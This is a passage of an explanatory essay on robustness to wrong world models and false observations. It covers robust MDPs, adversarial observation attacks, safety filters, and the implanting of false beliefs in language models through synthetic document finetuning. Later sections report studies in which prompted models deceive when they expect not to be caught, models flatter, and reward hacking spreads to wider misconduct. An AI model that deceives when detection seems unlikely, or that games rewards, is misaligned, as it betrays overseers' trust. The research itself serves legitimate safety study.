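Control theory has separate models for the two problems. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state and knows how likely each action is to have each effect. In a *robust Markov decision process*, it still sees the true state but is unsure of the effects. The designer specifies a set U of plausible transition models, such as all those close to the averages in a limited dataset, and an imaginary adversary picks the one that is worst for the agent. In the formulation of Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

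maximise over π: min { R(π, P) : P in U }

where R(π, P) is the total reward the agent can expect under transition model P, with later rewards counting for less.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, in which the adversary attacks the agent's view instead. When the true state is s, the agent sees a false state ν(s). This must come from a set B(s) of allowed mistakes, such as all positions within the error of a GPS receiver. The agent acts on what it sees, but the world moves on from the true state, following the normal rules. The agent's problem is now

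maximise over π: min { V(π, ν) : ν(s) in B(s) for every state s }

where V(π, ν) is the total reward it can expect when ν falsifies its view.

Both fields use the word "robust", and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing them. The distinction between the fields is not quite the same as the one between world-model errors and state errors, because an adversary that always falsifies a state in the same way acts like a faulty sensor. An agent that trusts the sensor has a wrong observation model as well as a wrong view of the present.

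Protection against one adversary may not help against the other. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for delivering a parcel. A crate blocks either the left or the right corridor, and the robot's camera shows which. The robot can also take a ramp, which is never blocked. One adversary can make the ramp too slippery to climb, and the other can swap left and right in the camera's picture.

| Policy | No adversary | Worst dynamics | Worst misperception |
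|---|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor that looks clear | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always take the ramp | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that follows its camera never uses the ramp, so a slippery ramp doesn't affect it, but a swapped picture sends it into the crate. A robot that always takes the ramp ignores the camera, so a swapped picture doesn't affect it, but it fails if the ramp is slippery. Handing the parcel to a porter would work against both adversaries, though it would be slower.

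An agent can sometimes correct a wrong rule without retraining. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state worth 1 point and the other to a bad state worth nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it has to follow the same policy on every visit, it can guarantee at most half the possible reward, by choosing at random. If it remembers what happened the first time, it can choose correctly from then on. When each step reduces the value of later rewards by 10%, memory raises the guaranteed total from about 2.4 to 4.3, out of a possible 4.7. This works because the adversary that sets the rule has to choose it at the start and keep it.

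Designers can calculate how large an error a policy can tolerate instead of preparing for the worst case. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) does this for observation models by finding the largest error that keeps a policy's value above a chosen minimum. In the tiger problem, for example, opening a door once one side leads by two reports breaks even when the agent's hearing is about 76% accurate, ignoring the cost of listening. A designer who knows that the hearing is at least that accurate doesn't need the exact figure to avoid a loss.

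### Training for wrong rules and false readings

Designers can prepare an agent for uncertain dynamics by varying its training environments, for example the mass and friction of simulated objects. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this helps agents move from simulation to the real world, but often makes them inefficient or too cautious. It describes training against false inputs as "orthogonal" to uncertain dynamics. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) likewise says that the suitable method depends on what the adversary disturbs. The benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) has separate modules for corrupting observations, actions and the environment, so researchers can test these disturbances alone or together.

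Training against false readings can reduce performance. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots to move, with and without an adversary that falsified their observations. The table shows the robots' average scores.

| Robot | Normal use: standard training | Normal use: trained against adversary | Worst attack: standard training | Worst attack: trained against adversary |
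|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

The robust agents did far better under attack but lost 32% to 72% of their normal score. Li and colleagues argue that this loss is not inevitable, because the same policy is best in normal use and under attack if the false readings are too small to change which action is best. In practice, a very strong adversary tends to trap training in safe but poor solutions, and adjusting the adversary's strength gave better results. Zhang and colleagues found that their method, which penalises an agent for acting very differently in similar-looking states, improved normal performance in several environments.

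### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Developers can also try to change a language model's beliefs directly. In *synthetic document finetuning*, they train the model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a chosen fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared it with stating the fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 prompts.

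One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked models to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. In tasks like these, models generally used the false facts whether they came from documents or from the prompt.

The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the models' beliefs. In one test, they told each model that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense. In another, a second model argued for the truth over four turns. The models often gave up beliefs that came from the prompt but mostly kept those that came from training, and some tried to persuade the second model. A correction in context therefore often fails to override a trained belief, which is useful if the belief is true but dangerous if it is false.

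Trained beliefs were weaker when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The prompts in this study were also at a disadvantage, because most of the facts they stated contradicted what the model had already learned. A prompt stating that a particular door is shut usually doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, so the weakness of prompts matters more for rules than for facts about the present.

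Later work has found that implanted beliefs can be shallower than they look. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), document training reliably changed models' answers to direct questions, but the new beliefs often did not show up in other tasks.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested a belief that developers might want to implant. Models that learn to *reward hack*, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that later hacking would not lead to wider misconduct. The models described hacking more favourably, but the misconduct still spread once they learned to hack. Presenting hacking as acceptable in the prompt while the models were learning to hack did prevent the spread. Jose and Stastny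 conclude that documents can add new associations predictably, but have unpredictable effects when they have to override existing ones.

A hybrid method trains a model to believe whatever appears in a marked section of its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the researchers put one fact at a time in that section and trained the model on 200 to 500 documents that assumed it. Stating a fact there had a stronger effect than ordinary prompting, but the resulting beliefs gave way more easily under repeated challenge than beliefs trained in with 10,000 documents each. That may be an advantage for facts about the present, which an agent should give up when the situation changes.

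### Keeping track of the present

Fresh observations correct a state error only if the agent combines them properly. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) use a separate program to do this. The program runs the standard belief update and passes only the resulting probabilities to a language model, which then chooses an action.

They tested this on the tiger problem with GPT-4o, an older model. Without the program, the model opened a door at once in all 40 games and avoided the tiger in 32. Its results were identical when it kept notes on its beliefs in ordinary language. With the program, it listened 1.45 times on average and avoided the tiger in 38 games. But in a repeat with 25 games, the same setup succeeded only 84% of the time, so the advantage may be smaller. On a larger task about attacking a computer network, the differences in reward were too small to distinguish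 from chance.

The program needs the right transition and observation models, and Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of its guarantees hold if those models are wrong. Rewards based on an agent's beliefs have the same weakness. Better tracking fixes state errors caused by poor bookkeeping, but it still propagates errors caused by a wrong rule.

### A safety margin that follows the prediction error

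Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, propose a method that responds to errors without identifying their cause. It works on robots that already have a *safety filter*, a program that takes over when the planned action looks dangerous. The filter relies on a world model's predictions, so a wrong prediction can make it intervene too late. At each step, the method does the following:

1. It compares the state the world model predicted with the state inferred from the latest observation. The distance between them is the prediction error.
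2. It chooses a radius that would have covered a certain share of past errors, initially 80%. After an error larger than the radius, the share rises by 4 percentage points. After a smaller error, it falls by 1.
3. It considers every state within that radius of the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum, and uses the lowest safety score it finds.
4. If that score is below a threshold, the filter replaces the planned action with a safer one.

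Suppose the safety score is the distance to an obstacle, the threshold is 0.3 metres, and the world model predicts a distance of 0.6 metres. If the radius is 0.1 metres, the worst case is 0.5 metres and the robot continues. If recent errors have increased the radius to 0.4 metres, the worst case is 0.2 metres, which is below the threshold, so the filter intervenes.

Cao and Bansal tested the method on both kinds of error. In a simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. The prediction error rose and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle, while the car crashed with the existing filters they used for comparison. One of those filters measured uncertainty by checking whether several predictions agreed, and they did agree because they were all wrong in the same way.

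The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a bin. They either jerked the tomato out of its dustpan or delayed the observations by two-thirds of a second. The method prevented many failures in both cases. With delayed observations, the best competing method prevented only half as many.

So the filter can add caution without identifying whether the rules or the readings are wrong, but only if the error causes a mismatch between prediction and observation. For the agent with the misjudged gauge, whose predictions all came true, the radius would have stayed small while the pump ran dry. The filter also reacts only after an error appears, and Cao and Bansal don't claim a formal guarantee of safety. It doesn't correct the world model or the delay, so someone still has to find the cause before the robot can work normally again.

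### Whether prior beliefs decide safe behaviour

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should focus less on rewards and more on what an agent is able to believe. In their main example, an agent can act honestly for 10 points or deceive. Deception earns 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if someone catches it. If p is the chance of getting caught, deception earns 100 − 200p points on average, so it beats honesty only when p is below 0.45.

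The agent doesn't know p and can consider only a limited range of values. If its range is 0 to 10%, it keeps deceiving even if it gets caught every time, because it can't raise its estimate above 10%. If its range is 90% to 100%, it never finds deception worthwhile. If its range is 10% to 60%, it may settle on honesty, but an optimistic guess can still lead it to deceive, and it gets no evidence about the risk while it is honest.

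Xu and colleagues created these three agents by giving models from six families different system prompts. The overconfident agents deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught. The pessimistic ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. The rest deceived less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely. The researchers conclude that safety depends on the agent's prior beliefs and doesn't vary continuously with the size of its rewards.

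The experiment supports a narrower claim, that changing the real risk may not change the behaviour of an agent whose beliefs cannot adjust to it. The size of the rewards still matters, because it determines the 45% threshold. If the penalty were 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would be about 8%, and the overconfident agent could learn that deception isn't worth the risk, since its range extends to 10%. If successful deception earned 2,000 points, with the original penalty, the threshold would be about 95%, and even the pessimistic agent might deceive. In the paper's own experiments on flattery, changing how often honesty and flattery were rewarded also shifted models from mostly honest to mostly flattering.

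It is also unclear whether the prompts changed what the models believed. A prompt that describes an agent as sure of escaping may work only as an instruction to take risks. Xu and colleagues suggest building in pessimism through training data or network design, but *Shallow Beliefs* gives reason to doubt that developers can reliably train in a belief that conflicts with what a model already associates with an action.

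Even if they could, the pessimistic agent would be honest only because it expected to get caught, and that expectation is false when there is no risk. The method deliberately introduces an error into the world model to restrain an agent whose goal still favours deception.

### Precautions that work for both errors

A good case for shared fixes starts with *calibrated* uncertainty, meaning events an agent considers 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. After one report, the robot that doubted its camera was only 75% sure the door was open. That is below its 80% limit, so it would look again without working out whether the door or the camera was the problem.

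Checking before an irreversible action also helps with both kinds of error. Suppose deleting a file gains 5 points if deletion is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, with a 4% chance of being wrong. Deleting without a check gains 0.8 points on average. A check that uses up 0.5 points and catches nine mistakes in ten raises this to 3.9. The calculation is the same whether the agent has confused two files or misunderstood what the delete command does.

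But a check that shares the original fault, such as a second look through the same scratched lens, catches nothing, and the average gain then falls to 0.3 points. The choice of check therefore depends on which errors are plausible.

| Possible fault | A check that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Chance misreading | A second reading |
| Stale information | A new reading with a reliable time stamp |
| Faulty sensor or tool | A different source, or a test with a known answer |
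| Wrong belief about an action's effects | A small trial that the agent can undo |

An agent that stops and reports failure when blocked has no reason to look for a dangerous workaround, whatever it believes about its surroundings. Stopping can also limit the damage from bad goals and careless conduct. In Anthropic's comparison, training a model on tasks that rewarded accepting failure also made its reasoning about evidence less biased.

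### What caution costs

Precautions can create new errors. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on its own and has a calculator that is right 99% of the time. To make the model suspicious of false results, developers train it with a calculator that is wrong half the time. When exactly one of them is right during this training, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is the model, so the model learns to keep its own answer.

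This habit is harmful with the normal calculator. In 1,000 questions, the model will reject 99 true results to avoid 9 false ones, and make 100 mistakes instead of 10. The training was meant to prevent state errors, but it taught the model a wrong base rate for tool failures, which is a world-model error. Developers can reduce this risk by making faults about as common in training as they are in use, or by telling the model how reliable each tool is.

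Too much distrust can still do less harm than too much trust. If a tiger agent with 85% accurate hearing believes the figure is 65%, it waits for a lead of five before opening a door. After subtracting the points lost to listening, it earns about 2.8 points per opening, versus 4.0 for an agent that knows the true figure, and it opens fewer than half as many doors in the same time. That loss is modest when the penalty for meeting the tiger is 100 points, but the extra caution would not be worthwhile if the penalty were small.

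Extreme caution can prevent an agent from doing anything useful. When Chattopadhayay and Halder stopped their program from learning from observations, its belief stayed at even odds, and in 23 of 25 games the agent listened until time ran out. In Cao and Bansal's simulations with a robot arm, one rival filter had the fewest failures when the world model no longer matched the observations, but it often made the robot stall. Their own filter also left more tasks unfinished in those conditions. They consider this better than failure, because a robot can try again after stopping but can't restore a vase it has broken. That reasoning doesn't apply where delay is harmful, as with the shipment of insulin that had to reach a clinic before closing time.
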